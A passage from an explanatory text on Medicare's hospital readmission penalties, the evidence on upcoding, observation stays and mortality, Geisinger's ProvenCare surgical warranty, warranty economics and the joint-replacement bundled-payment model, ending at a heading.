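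For each condition, CMS multiplies the hospital's base payments by the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the hospital's total base payments. Medicare reduces the base payment for every Medicare stay in the penalty year by that percentage, up to 3%, even for patients who were not readmitted.

MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) gives the example of a hospital that has 100 patients with a condition for which the national readmission rate is 20%. Medicare pays $10,000 per stay. The hospital is expected to have 20 readmissions but has 24, which the blending reduces to 22, so the ratio is 22 ÷ 20 = 1.10. The penalty is 10% of the $1 million that Medicare paid for the 100 original stays, or $100,000. If all four extra patients came back to the same hospital, it earned about $40,000 from them. The penalty is two and a half times that revenue and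 five times the $20,000 price of the two excess readmissions that remain after blending.

The factor of five comes from the national rate. Let N be the number of original stays, P the payment for each, q the national readmission rate and E the excess after blending:

penalty = (N × P) × E ÷ (N × q) = P × E ÷ q

Dividing by a rate of 0.20 is the same as multiplying by 5. MedPAC puts the readmission rate for hip and knee replacement at about 4%, which makes the multiplier 25, so one excess readmission after a $12,000 operation would cost the hospital $300,000. The multiplier also rises as hospitals improve: if the national rate fell from 20% to 16%, the multiplier would rise from 5 to 6.25. MedPAC supports the penalty in principle but thinks it is too large in some cases, and has suggested dropping the multiplier and setting a fixed target in advance. The formula is written into the law, so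 only Congress can change it.

These large numbers apply only to hospitals with more readmissions than average. The table shows how much one more readmission costs the hospital in the example and two other hospitals of the same size. The blending halves the effect of each extra case, so the extra penalty is $25,000 rather than $50,000.

| Hospital's position | Payment for the second stay | Extra penalty | Net, before the cost of care |
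|---|---|---|---|
| Above-average readmissions | $10,000 | $25,000 | −$15,000 |
| Well below average | $10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Already at the 3% cap | $10,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |

Few hospitals reach the cap (1.8% did in 2017, by KFF's count), so the middle row matters more. A hospital whose readmission rate is already below average still loses revenue when it prevents more readmissions, just as it did before 2012. It can't be sure of staying below the average, though, because the average changes and CMS doesn't calculate it until years later. The penalties for fiscal year 2018, for example, depended on patients discharged between July 2013 and June 2016.

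### The early verdict

By 2016 the programme looked like a success. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2016) reported that between 2007 and 2015 the readmission rate fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for the targeted conditions and from 15.3% to 13.1% for other conditions. The fall was fastest between the passage of the law in March 2010 and the first penalties in October 2012, which makes sense because hospitals knew that Medicare would judge them on records from before the penalties began. The federal health department estimated that Medicare patients had avoided 565,000 readmissions by May 2015, and most hospital administrators in a survey said the programme had greatly affected their efforts to reduce readmissions.

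Readmissions also fell more at hospitals that faced the penalty than at those that did not, and more for the conditions it covered than for others. By 2019 opinion had shifted, and *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that year, described at least part of the effect as an illusion. The doubt comes from the way Medicare and researchers adjust for how sick patients are.

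### Risk adjustment and upcoding

A hospital that takes very sick patients can have more readmissions than one that takes mild cases, even if its care is better. Risk adjustment corrects for this by comparing each hospital's readmissions with the number expected for its patients, which a statistical model predicts from their age, sex and medical history. The medical history comes from diagnosis codes on hospitals' and doctors' bills, so the correction depends partly on what the hospitals being judged write down.

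This example assumes there are only two kinds of pneumonia patient and, for simplicity, ignores blending. Nationally, 10% of patients with no other recorded illness are readmitted, and 30% of those with recorded heart disease are. A hospital treats 100 patients, and 22 of them are readmitted. In the second row of the table, the patients and their care are the same, but the coders have added mild heart disease to the records of 15 patients whose earlier records left it out.

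| | No other illness recorded | Heart disease recorded | Expected readmissions | Actual readmissions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 20 | 22 | 1.10 |
| After fuller coding | 35 | 65 | 23 | 22 | 0.96 |

The hospital has gone from worse than average to better than average and no longer owes a penalty. This could happen without anyone lying, because the 15 patients did have heart disease. Most researchers use "upcoding" for both this kind of fuller recording and fraud.

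Now suppose every hospital does the same. The 15 added patients have only mild disease and are still readmitted at a rate of 10%, so the national rate for patients with recorded heart disease drops from 30% to about 25%. CMS compares hospitals within the same period, so once its model reflects the new rate, the first hospital's expected readmissions return to 20 and its ratio to 1.10. An average hospital that had not changed its coding would now have 17.7 expected readmissions and 20 actual ones, giving it a ratio of 1.13 and a penalty. So upcoding helps a hospital only if it upcodes more than the others, and a hospital that upcodes less can pay for failures it did not have. According to Brown University's *Quality of care at rural hospitals may not differ as much* (2020), differences in coding had made death rates at small rural hospitals look worse than they were compared with other hospitals.

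When researchers compare years by applying one model to the whole period, patients seem to get sicker, which raises the expected number of readmissions and lowers the adjusted rate even if just as many people are readmitted.

Hospitals had a reason to record more diagnoses long before the readmission penalty, because secondary diagnoses also move a patient into a better-paid group. In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues measured how much hospitals did this, using 37.9 million stays covered by all kinds of insurer in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin between 2011 and 2019. Stays in the highest severity level rose 41%, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents, although the average length of stay remained about 4.9 days.

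To separate changes in coding from changes in illness, Crespin and colleagues fitted a model on the early years that predicted a top-level code from the patient's age, sex, earlier health, insurer, hospital and length of stay, then applied it to later patients. The model predicted growth of 13%, which leaves about two-thirds of the increase unexplained. They treat the two-thirds as an upper bound, because some patients may have been sicker in ways that discharge records do not show. They estimated that the extra coding was associated with $14.6 billion in hospital payments across the country in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare.

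The growth in some diagnosis codes is hard to explain by patients becoming sicker. Among patients admitted for heart failure, the share coded as having acute on chronic diastolic heart failure rose from 2.7% in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. Coders had received new guidance in 2017 on how to specify the type of heart failure. Electronic records, which make it easier to add a diagnosis, also spread from 28% of hospitals in 2011 to 96% in 2019.

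Gaming the readmission penalty is harder than upcoding for payment. CMS calculates a patient's risk score mainly from bills for the 12 months before the stay and ignores many diagnoses that appear only during the stay. To game the penalty, a hospital would have to code earlier care more aggressively, and another hospital or doctor may have provided that care. Much of the extra coding that affected readmission rates was therefore probably a by-product of coding for payment or had no motive behind it.

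### A longer claim form

Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) were among the first to show how much coding contributed to the fall in readmissions. They compared 3,259 hospitals that faced the penalty with 1,115 small rural hospitals that did not, using 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. According to *Hospital readmission reduction*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, the number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at the hospitals facing the penalty and 20% at the others. The researchers attributed 63% of the fall in readmissions to coding. They said they could not tell how much of the change was gaming and how much was a real rise in illness.

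MedPAC objected to the choice of comparison group. Medicare pays the rural hospitals, which have "critical access" status, their actual costs instead of a fixed amount, so they had less to gain from thorough coding regardless of readmissions. Many also use the same beds for ordinary care and for recovery, so a patient can be discharged and readmitted without leaving the bed. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 63%, but the problem remains, because the adjusted readmission rate would also fall if hospitals coded more for payment reasons.

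*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more mundane explanation for the apparent drop in readmissions. Until the end of 2010, the electronic form on which hospitals billed Medicare had room for nine diagnoses, plus one for the cause of an injury. The new version had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions carried nine or ten diagnoses, which suggests that many patients had more illnesses than the form could hold. In January 2011, 70% carried eleven or more. The form changed in the middle of the period when readmissions seemed to be dropping fastest.

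To test how much this mattered, Ody and colleagues calculated the adjusted readmission rate twice, once with every diagnosis and once with only the first nine on each claim. The two series were practically identical until December 2010 and then separated. With all the codes, the rate fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster after the law passed than before. With only the first nine, the difference was 0.54 points, or 48% smaller. Hospitals tended to list the most important diagnoses first both before and after the change, so the first nine codes are a fair approximation of what the old form would have shown.

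Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, looked for changes at the same date in 48 million hospital stays. The average number of illness categories recorded per patient jumped by 18% on 1 January 2011, but patients' ages did not. The extra codes did little to identify who would be readmitted. Researchers score models that predict readmission by how often they rate a readmitted patient as riskier than one who was not readmitted, and random guessing scores 50%. Adding information about illnesses raised the score from 60.9% to 64.7% before the change and from 60.4% to 65.1% after it, so the gain grew by less than one point. Risk adjustment for readmissions is therefore weak even with full information.

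### What remains after the coding

Even when only nine diagnosis codes were counted, readmission rates at hospitals facing the penalty fell 1.35 percentage points more in the 30 months after the law passed than they would have on the earlier trend. But Ody and colleagues found that most of the evidence linking this fall to the penalty depended on how earlier researchers had compared the groups. Targeted conditions started with higher readmission rates than other conditions. A fall from 20% to 18% and a fall from 10% to 9% are both improvements of a tenth, but the first is twice as large in percentage points. When they compared proportional changes, the targeted conditions had improved no faster than the others, and the hospitals facing the penalty had improved no faster than the exempt ones.

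They concluded that the programme may have done nothing, or may have reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested. A reduction everywhere is plausible because a hospital that hires a nurse to call patients after discharge will probably have the nurse call all of them. In that case, the untargeted conditions were not a proper control group.

Raw rates avoid the coding problem. MedPAC reported that the share of all Medicare patients who had an unplanned readmission fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016. (It had first reported 15.0%, but that figure left out readmissions after the end of the fiscal year.) Raw rates fell until 2014 and have since been roughly flat. From 2010 to 2016, they fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, and by an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. The heart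 failure rate started at about 24%, so it fell by around 9% in proportional terms, compared with under 7% for all conditions together. Rates for the targeted conditions therefore seem to have fallen slightly more even in proportional terms, at least on this measure and over this longer period.

MedPAC also thinks the raw figures understate the improvement, because admitted patients really were getting sicker. From 2010 to 2017, admissions per person fell by 9% for heart failure and 22% for pneumonia, presumably because doctors were treating milder cases outside hospital. The share of heart failure patients who went home needing no nursing help fell from 49.1% to 45.1%. Neither figure depends on diagnosis coding the way a severity score does. MedPAC estimated that by 2016 fewer readmissions were saving Medicare a net total of about $1.5 billion a year, nearly three times what hospitals paid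 in penalties.

Other comparisons give mixed evidence on whether the programme reduced readmissions. *Comparison of Hospital Readmission After Total Hip and Total Knee Arthroplasty* compared joint replacement, which the programme covers, with spinal surgery, which it does not. Readmissions fell equally for both just after the law passed, then levelled off for the spinal patients but kept falling for the joint patients until the penalties began. But *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients, and so more money at risk, did not improve faster. Lee and colleagues found the same for infections under the 2008 nonpayment rule.

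In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), the economist Atul Gupta compared hospitals by how likely they were to have above-average readmission rates, and so how strong an incentive they faced. He concluded that the penalty reduced readmissions, partly through better care and partly because hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who returned. This is the best evidence that the penalty itself changed behaviour, because it doesn't need an exempt group that resembles the penalised one. Together with the raw rates, it makes a modest effect more likely than no effect.

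### Patients who return without being admitted

A patient who comes back to the emergency department can spend a night or two in a hospital bed "under observation". The patient may receive the same tests and drugs as an inpatient, but Medicare treats the stay as outpatient care and does not count it as a readmission. Nights under observation also do not count towards the three inpatient days that Medicare normally requires before it pays for a nursing facility, so patients can miss out on that coverage. If hospitals had simply relabelled returning patients, readmissions would have fallen without any improvement in patients' health.

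Observation stays grew quickly after 2010, but MedPAC calculated that they could account for at most 20% to 25% of the fall in readmissions between 2011 and 2013. Even that share may have had little to do with the penalty, because observation stays of 24 hours or more grew almost equally among patients who had left hospital in the previous 30 days (22.2%) and among Medicare patients in general (22.1%), most of whom could not have counted as readmissions. Zuckerman and colleagues also found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions did not have larger increases in observation stays.

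The more likely cause was another Medicare incentive. From 2010, CMS let private auditors review hospital bills and keep 9% to 12.5% of what they recovered. Short inpatient stays were the most profitable target, since an auditor could argue that the patient never needed admission and claim a share of the whole payment. According to MedPAC, denied claims grew from $60 million in 2010 to $2.1 billion in 2012. Hospitals protected themselves by keeping less seriously ill patients under observation instead of admitting them. During this period, observation stays rose by 14.1% and one-day inpatient stays fell by 9.6%. After CMS restricted the auditors, denials fell to $280 million in 2015.

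Emergency visits show a similar pattern. Visits after discharge increased by 1.9% for conditions in the programme and by 2.1% for the rest, and such visits hardly changed as a share of all emergency visits between 2010 and 2016. So some care shifted, but too little to explain the fall in readmissions. Gupta's finding that hospitals became more selective about admitting returning patients is compatible with this, since the patients they didn't admit could have gone home, to observation or to a clinic.

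### Whether more patients died

Admitting fewer returning patients is harmless if the patients not admitted did not need hospital care. If some did need it, the penalty could have caused deaths that the readmission measure would not count, because a patient who dies at home ten days after discharge has not been readmitted.

Ankur Gupta and colleagues (2017) studied 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. After adjusting for how sick the patients were, they found that the share who died within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3% after the law passed. MedPAC pointed out that the use of hospice care, which is for dying patients, doubled during the study period. When Ankur Gupta and colleagues left out hospice patients, the rise in deaths within 30 days was no longer statistically significant, but a smaller rise in deaths within a year remained. The study did not check whether deaths rose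 most at the hospitals that cut readmissions most.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) made the strongest case that the penalties harmed patients, in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. They compared death rates in the 30 days after discharge, across about 8 million hospital stays, with the trend before the programme. After the penalties began, the death rate rose by about 0.25 percentage points more than the earlier trend for heart failure and 0.4 points more for pneumonia, with no such increase for heart attack. The increase was mostly among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed care.

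However, the same study found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, including deaths in hospital, for any of the three conditions. If hospitals send more dying patients home or to hospice, deaths after discharge go up and deaths in hospital go down, even if the total number of deaths stays the same. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, looked at deaths both in hospital and after discharge and found no increase that they could link to the programme.

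MedPAC also counted both kinds of death, from admission until 30 days after discharge. Between 2010 and 2016, raw death rates fell for heart attack and pneumonia but rose for heart failure, continuing a rise that began before the law. After risk adjustment, death rates fell for all three conditions. Hospitals that reduced readmissions more also tended to reduce deaths slightly more. An earlier study of about 3,500 hospitals by Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) had found the same, although the correlation for heart failure was only 0.066, close to zero.

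MedPAC's adjusted figures are open to the same objection as the early readmission studies. If fuller coding makes patients look sicker, adjusted death rates fall even if no fewer patients die. If patients really became much sicker after 2010, the raw figures understate the improvement in readmissions, and the rise in heart failure deaths is no surprise. If the extra illness was mostly coding, readmissions improved less and the heart failure deaths are more worrying. Anyone who relies on MedPAC's adjusted death rates therefore ought to give the programme more credit for readmissions, rather than attribute that improvement to coding.

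Changes in diagnosis coding can easily make death rates misleading, as happened with pneumonia. In late 2016, hospitals were instructed to record patients who had both COPD and a lung infection as COPD cases. Pneumonia admissions then fell by 50,000 in a year, and COPD admissions rose by 71,000. Recorded death rates rose in both groups because the reclassified patients were less ill than the average pneumonia patient but more ill than the average COPD patient. When MedPAC combined the two groups, the death rate had fallen slightly, from 14.0% to 13.9%.

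The economist Gupta, who compared hospitals with strong and weak incentives, also found no increase in deaths. On balance, the evidence is against a general rise in mortality. It is less reassuring for heart failure, where raw deaths rose and emergency departments often find it hard to judge whether a patient needs a bed. MedPAC thinks the incentive on readmissions is too strong. In 2019 it recommended replacing Medicare's separate hospital quality programmes with a single one that would weight readmissions and deaths equally.

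### Hospitals that treat poor patients

A hospital has little control over what happens once a patient goes home. Someone without a car may miss the follow-up appointment, and someone living alone may have nobody to help with meals or medicines. For most of its first six years, the programme made no allowance for these circumstances. KFF estimated that for 2017, Medicare would penalise 86% of the hospitals with the highest share of low-income patients and 66% of those with the lowest. The average penalty, counting hospitals that paid nothing, was 0.69% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

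CMS had resisted an adjustment because it would hold hospitals with poor patients to a lower standard. Some evidence supports its position. A federal study found that hospitals with many low-income patients had worse results even after allowing for the patients' own incomes, so the gap was not entirely outside the hospitals' control. Research cited by MedPAC found that these hospitals also improved faster than others under the programme. But a penalty takes money from a hospital that may need it to improve, and since 2013 MedPAC had favoured comparing hospitals with similar ones.

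Under a 2016 law, CMS has since October 2018 sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, and judged each hospital against the median of its own group. In fiscal year 2026 the average penalty was 0.33% for the group with the highest share and 0.35% for the group with the lowest, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS*. The gap in penalties has closed, but these figures don't measure whether poor patients now return to hospital less often. Because states set their own rules for Medicaid, two hospitals with equally poor patients can also land in different groups.

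### The programme in 2026

The current penalties took effect on 1 October 2026 and apply to 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, up from 2,304 (78%) a year earlier (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). The share was also 78% in 2015. The share is a poor measure of progress because each hospital is compared with others and can be penalized for doing badly on just one condition. Most penalties are small. In fiscal year 2026, only 240 hospitals, about 8%, lost 1% or more, and 641 lost nothing. The American Hospital Association, quoted by Advisory Board (2025), suggested that more hospitals faced higher penalties in fiscal year 2026 partly because CMS had brought back pneumonia data, which it had left out during the COVID-19 pandemic.

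This year's calculation is the first to include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare beneficiaries. The larger numbers should make the measured rates less dependent on luck, but Medicare can now penalise hospitals for the effects of insurers' decisions. In the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025), Akin Demehin of the American Hospital Association warned that private insurers can delay or refuse approval for nursing care after discharge, which makes a return to hospital more likely.

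CMS has also decided to add a seventh condition, sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), hospitals will receive two years of confidential reports with their estimated penalties before the measure affects payments in fiscal year 2030. Australia's hospitals made most of their improvement during a similar trial year. But sepsis is one of the five diagnoses for which Crespin and colleagues found the largest increases in upcoded stays.

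## Surgery sold with a warranty

In February 2006, Geisinger Health System, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, began charging one price for planned heart bypass surgery and any related care over the next 90 days. If a patient came back with an infected wound, Geisinger treated it and sent no further bill. It did this voluntarily, more than six years before Medicare began to penalise hospitals for readmissions. Geisinger named the programme ProvenCare, and newspapers called it a warranty.

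Flat fees for bypass surgery already existed. In 1984 the surgeon Denton Cooley charged an average of $13,800 for the hospital and doctors together, while Medicare paid over $24,500 on average, according to *Using decision trees to determine participation in bundled payments in sepsis cases*. Geisinger also took responsibility for complications after the patient had gone home.

### How the price worked

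Geisinger charged its usual flat fee plus half of what the insurer would normally expect to spend on complications over the 90 days, according to Managed Care's *Leading With Its Heart Program*. It covered the full cost of any complications, including return stays that typically cost $12,000 to $15,000.

The table compares the warranty with the paid repair and nonpayment rules from earlier sections, using invented round numbers. A hospital operates on 100 patients, and 20 of them normally have a complication. Treating each complication costs the hospital $10,000, and an insurer that covered the treatment would pay $12,000. The insurer would therefore expect to pay $240,000 for complications, and the warranty adds half of that to the price.

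| Rule | Hospital's result with 20 complications | With 10 complications | Insurer pays for complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid repair | +$40,000 | +$20,000 | $240,000, or $120,000 if they halve |
| Nonpayment | −$200,000 | −$100,000 | $0 |
| Warranty at half the expected cost | −$80,000 | +$20,000 | $120,000 either way |

Halving the complications is worth $100,000 to the hospital under both nonpayment and the warranty, so the warranty gives no stronger reason to prevent any particular complication. But under the warranty the hospital receives $120,000 in advance, which it can spend on prevention, and it makes a profit if it has fewer than 12 complications. Under nonpayment, the best it can do is lose nothing. So a hospital might volunteer for a warranty, while Medicare had to impose nonpayment.

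The hospital keeps this profit only while the price stays the same. If the insurer recalculated the price from the new record of 10 complications, the added amount would drop to $60,000 and the hospital would lose $40,000 a year at its improved complication rate. Thomas Bodenheimer, a specialist in chronic care quoted by Managed Care, argued that in a good system with few complications, the extra 50% would probably be more than an insurer was willing to pay.

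At first the insurer was Geisinger's own health plan, which had about 210,000 members, so the money moved from one part of the organisation to another. Geisinger did not have to settle this with an outside buyer. In 2007 it was trying to license the programme to other insurers, and Aetna expressed interest.

### Forty steps

Geisinger standardised the operation to keep complications below the level used to set the price. *Geisinger Links Quality with Reimbursement* (Steele, Bothe and Paulus, 2007) describes how its seven heart surgeons, each with their own habits, agreed on 40 steps from national guidelines, covering care from the first office visit to rehabilitation. The steps included giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut (two hours for vancomycin), giving aspirin within a day of surgery, and later checking that the patient was taking it.

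Prompts in the electronic record reminded staff of each step. A surgeon could skip a step by writing down the reason. If the team forgot a step required before surgery, Geisinger cancelled the operation, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Group Offers Guarantee on Heart Surgery*.

One step was to confirm that the patient met the national criteria for surgery. This matters under a fixed price because a hospital that profits from each operation could also earn more by operating on people who don't need it.

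### The first evaluation

Casale and colleagues at Geisinger published the results in the *Annals of Surgery* in October 2007. They compared the 117 patients who had planned bypass surgery in the programme's first year with 137 patients who had it in 2005. At the start, 59% of patients received all 40 steps. The share reached 100% after three months, fell to 86% over the next three, then returned to 100% and stayed there.

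The effect on patients is much less clear.

| Outcome | 2005 patients (137) | ProvenCare patients (117) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 53 (39%) | 41 (35%) | 0.55 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 9 (6.6%) | 7 (6.0%) | 0.99 |
| Died from the operation | 2 (1.4%) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Deep wound infection | 1 (0.7%) | 1 (0.9%) | 1.00 |
| Went home rather than to another facility | 111 (81%) | 106 (91%) | 0.03 |

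Average length of stay also fell, from 6.3 to 5.3 days, and hospital charges fell by 5.2%. Most of the medical outcomes improved, but only the improvement in discharge to home was statistically significant. Casale and colleagues tested nine outcomes. If the programme had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would have been about a one in three chance that at least one reached significance.

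The study was too small to find a realistic improvement. Complications fell by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 points fewer to 8 points more. A study would need about 670 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of readmissions. Geisinger's results were already good, and Steele and colleagues, who ran the organisation, said this made a statistical difference hard to show.

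The comparison group had surgery a year earlier, a weakness that more patients would not have fixed. The study can't distinguish the effects of ProvenCare from those of anything else that changed between 2005 and 2006, such as a new drug or a general trend towards shorter stays. Geisinger also introduced the checklist, the prompts and the price together. Even if patients did better, the study can't separate the effect of the warranty from that of the checklist, which a hospital could adopt without changing its prices.

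Later reports were more favourable. Today's Hospitalist's *Medicine that comes with a warranty* reported a 44% fall in 30-day readmissions, and Health Data Management's *Geisinger Expands Evidence-Based ProvenCare Treatment Lines* said Geisinger had reduced complications while raising its profit margin by 17%. A seller that offers a warranty hopes to earn more by failing less often. But these figures also compare Geisinger with its own past.

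### Why a seller would offer a warranty

The same warranty costs a bad seller more than a good one. *Surgical Warranties to Improve Quality and Efficiency in Elective Colon Surgery* examined 51,602 planned bowel operations at 632 American hospitals and calculated a warranty price by multiplying the chance of a bad outcome by its predicted cost. Overall, 7.8% of the operations had a bad outcome. For hospitals with acceptable results and costs, routine care came to $9,843 a patient and the warranty to $1,294 on average, plus $276 set aside for extreme cases. A hospital that charged the same price but had twice the rate of bad outcomes would lose an average of about $1,294 per patient.

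The economist Michael Spence used this difference in 1977 to argue that firms with better products offer bigger warranties, so buyers can judge quality by warranty size. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached a different result for a single seller whose product nobody has tried before. Many buyers of new AI systems face the same situation.

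Grossman's argument starts with a seller who knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie about it, but can stay silent. If the label promises at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so every seller gains by telling the whole truth.

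Many sellers can't prove their product's quality in words, but both sides can see whether the product fails. Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works and $400 if it breaks. A full warranty pays the buyer $600 after a breakdown, so the buyer gets $1,000 of value either way and will pay up to that much without knowing how reliable the machine is. At that price, a seller whose machines break 10% of the time keeps $940 on average after warranty payments, while one whose machines break half the time keeps $700.

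Now a seller offers the machine for $800 with no warranty. A reliable seller would never do this, because it can get $940 with the warranty. An unreliable one would, because $800 is more than $700. The buyer therefore concludes that the machine is probably unreliable and worth only $700 on average, and refuses. As a result, every seller offers the full warranty. In Grossman's result, buyers can no longer identify good sellers by their warranties, but they can infer that a seller offering less than full cover is probably unreliable.

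Grossman was surprised that warranties are not more common, given how well they work in theory. Patients can buy health insurance, for example, but not usually from their own doctor. The argument applies only loosely to ProvenCare, because an insurer pays most of the bill and so gets most of the benefit of the promise. The promise was also far from a full warranty. The health economist Mark Pauly told Managed Care that the five-year warranty on his BMW covered whatever it took to get the car running again, while Geisinger guaranteed no particular result for the patient. He pointed out that a patient who died on the operating table would be a financial win for the programme, because there would be no follow-up care to pay for. Nothing in the results suggests that Geisinger acted on this incentive, and none of its 117 patients died from the operation. But a warranty that covers only the cost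 of repair, and not the harm, does not charge the provider for the most serious failures.

### When the buyer can also cause the failure

Grossman assumed that the buyer can't affect whether the product fails, but drivers can skip oil changes and heart patients can keep smoking. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) studies the case in which both sides affect how a product performs and neither can be held to a promise of care. "Moral hazard" means taking less care because someone else will bear the cost. A full warranty gives the seller the strongest reason to be careful and the buyer the weakest.

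Suppose a failure costs $600, and the seller and the buyer can each make it 30 percentage points less likely by taking care. Care by either side is then worth $180. If care costs each side $60, each side is careful if it bears more than a third of the loss. A warranty that covers half the loss therefore makes both careful, while a full warranty makes only the seller careful. If care costs each side $100, each needs to bear more than about 56% of the loss. Those shares add up to more than the whole loss, so no warranty can make both sides careful, even though care by both is still worth its cost.

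This explains why most warranties are partial. *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) uses the same idea to explain why coverage usually shrinks over time and ends long before the product wears out. It finds that under certain conditions a two-period warranty can even get both sides to take the ideal amount of care.

Patients who joined Geisinger's programme signed a "patient compact" with about 25 commitments, such as watching their diet, keeping appointments and reporting problems. Casale and colleagues considered measuring nicotine levels and cancelling the warranty for patients who missed appointments or rehabilitation, but rejected this as too harsh. The warranty probably changed patients' incentives little, because they already had health insurance and would still suffer any heart attack that came from skipping their tablets. A full warranty would reduce buyers'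 care much more for a product whose failure costs them only money.

### Medicare sets a price for the whole episode

Medicare has tried a similar arrangement, called bundled payment, on a much larger scale. The buyer sets one price for an episode of care, and the hospital gains or loses money depending on what the episode costs. Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement, which began in April 2016, made hospitals responsible for the cost of a patient's hip or knee replacement stay and nearly all care in the 90 days after discharge.

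Medicare kept paying every hospital, doctor and nursing facility as usual. Once a year, it compared each hospital's average spending per episode with a target. Hospitals below the target received a bonus, and from 2017 those above it had to pay money back. Medicare adjusted the amounts using measures of quality, including complication rates.

Medicare chose the participants by lottery, which is very rare for a payment reform. It drew 75 of 196 eligible metropolitan areas, and hospitals there had to take part unless they were already in an earlier bundled-payment programme. It later dropped eight of the areas. *Two-year evaluation of mandatory bundled payments for joint replacement* (Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues, 2019) compared all 75 with the other 121, so the dropped areas could not bias the result. The data covered about 280,000 operations in the selected areas and 377,000 in the others.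 Because of the lottery, the study avoids the main weakness of the research on infections and readmissions, where hospitals facing a penalty differed from those that did not.

Payments to hospitals and other facilities fell by $812 more per episode in the selected areas than elsewhere, a reduction of 3.1%. Complications fell about equally in both groups, from 4.72% to 4.15% of episodes in the selected areas and from 4.56% to 4.00% elsewhere. The estimated effect was −0.04 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.2 points either way, which rules out an improvement much larger than a twentieth of the complication rate. Readmissions within 90 days fell by 0.6 points relative to the other areas, but this was one of many secondary outcomes, which Barnett and colleagues treat as exploratory.

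Nearly all the savings came from sending fewer patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities, and for shorter stays. Before the programme, those facilities accounted for about $6,500 of the $30,500 that Medicare spent on an average episode, while readmissions and other later hospital stays accounted for about $1,500. The programme rewarded lower spending, and failures are only a small part of spending, so a hospital trying to beat its target had far more to gain from shortening a stay in a nursing facility than from preventing a joint infection. Barnett and colleagues also warn that their billing data don't measure pain or how well patients could walk, so patients who went home sooner may have recovered less well.

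Spending, including doctors' fees, fell by $1,084 per episode, but Medicare paid hospitals $872 of that in bonuses. Its net saving was only $212, or 0.7%.

A fixed price also gives hospitals a reason to avoid patients who are likely to be expensive, and at first Medicare adjusted the target price only for hip fractures. The share of patients in the riskiest quarter did not change significantly (−0.1 percentage points, P=0.81). But the share who had joined Medicare because of a disability, initially 15.7%, fell by 0.6 points relative to the other areas. Some surgeons may have turned away disabled patients, although the shift was too small to explain much of the savings.

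### Choosing to take part, and resetting the price

In 2018, Medicare let hospitals in 33 of the areas leave the programme, according to *The spillover effects of Medicare's comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model*. A hospital that expects to beat its target has reason to stay, and one that expects to owe money will leave. In Spence's argument, a firm offers a bigger warranty because its product is better, but a hospital may accept one because the target price is generous. Medicare lost money over the programme's first five years, largely because of the voluntary participants, according to Becker's Spine Review's *10 years after CMS' first mandatory bundled payment model*. The programme saved money on hospitals that had to take part until 2020, when a pandemic rule removed their risk of having to repay, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR) Model*.

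Medicare made the programme mandatory again in October 2021 for most of the remaining hospitals. It also began basing each target on the most recent year of spending rather than the last three, so a hospital's savings lowered its target sooner. CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the programme saved $112.7 million from then until the end of 2023, with spending per episode $975 lower and no measurable change in quality. But about 60% of hospitals owed money in 2023, more than in any earlier year, and the average repayment was $404 per episode. The target for the most common type of operation had dropped from $24,287 in the first year to $20,794, partly because many simpler operations had moved to outpatient clinics.

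Hospitals with poorer patients fared worst, as they did under the readmission penalties. *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* (Kim, Meath and colleagues, 2019) found that hospitals with many low-income patients cut spending as much as others, but had to cut more to earn a bonus and earned one less often. In 2023, 27 of the 32 hospitals with the largest repayments per episode were safety-net hospitals. By then, Medicare had begun adjusting targets for patients' age, poverty and other illnesses.

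### TEAM

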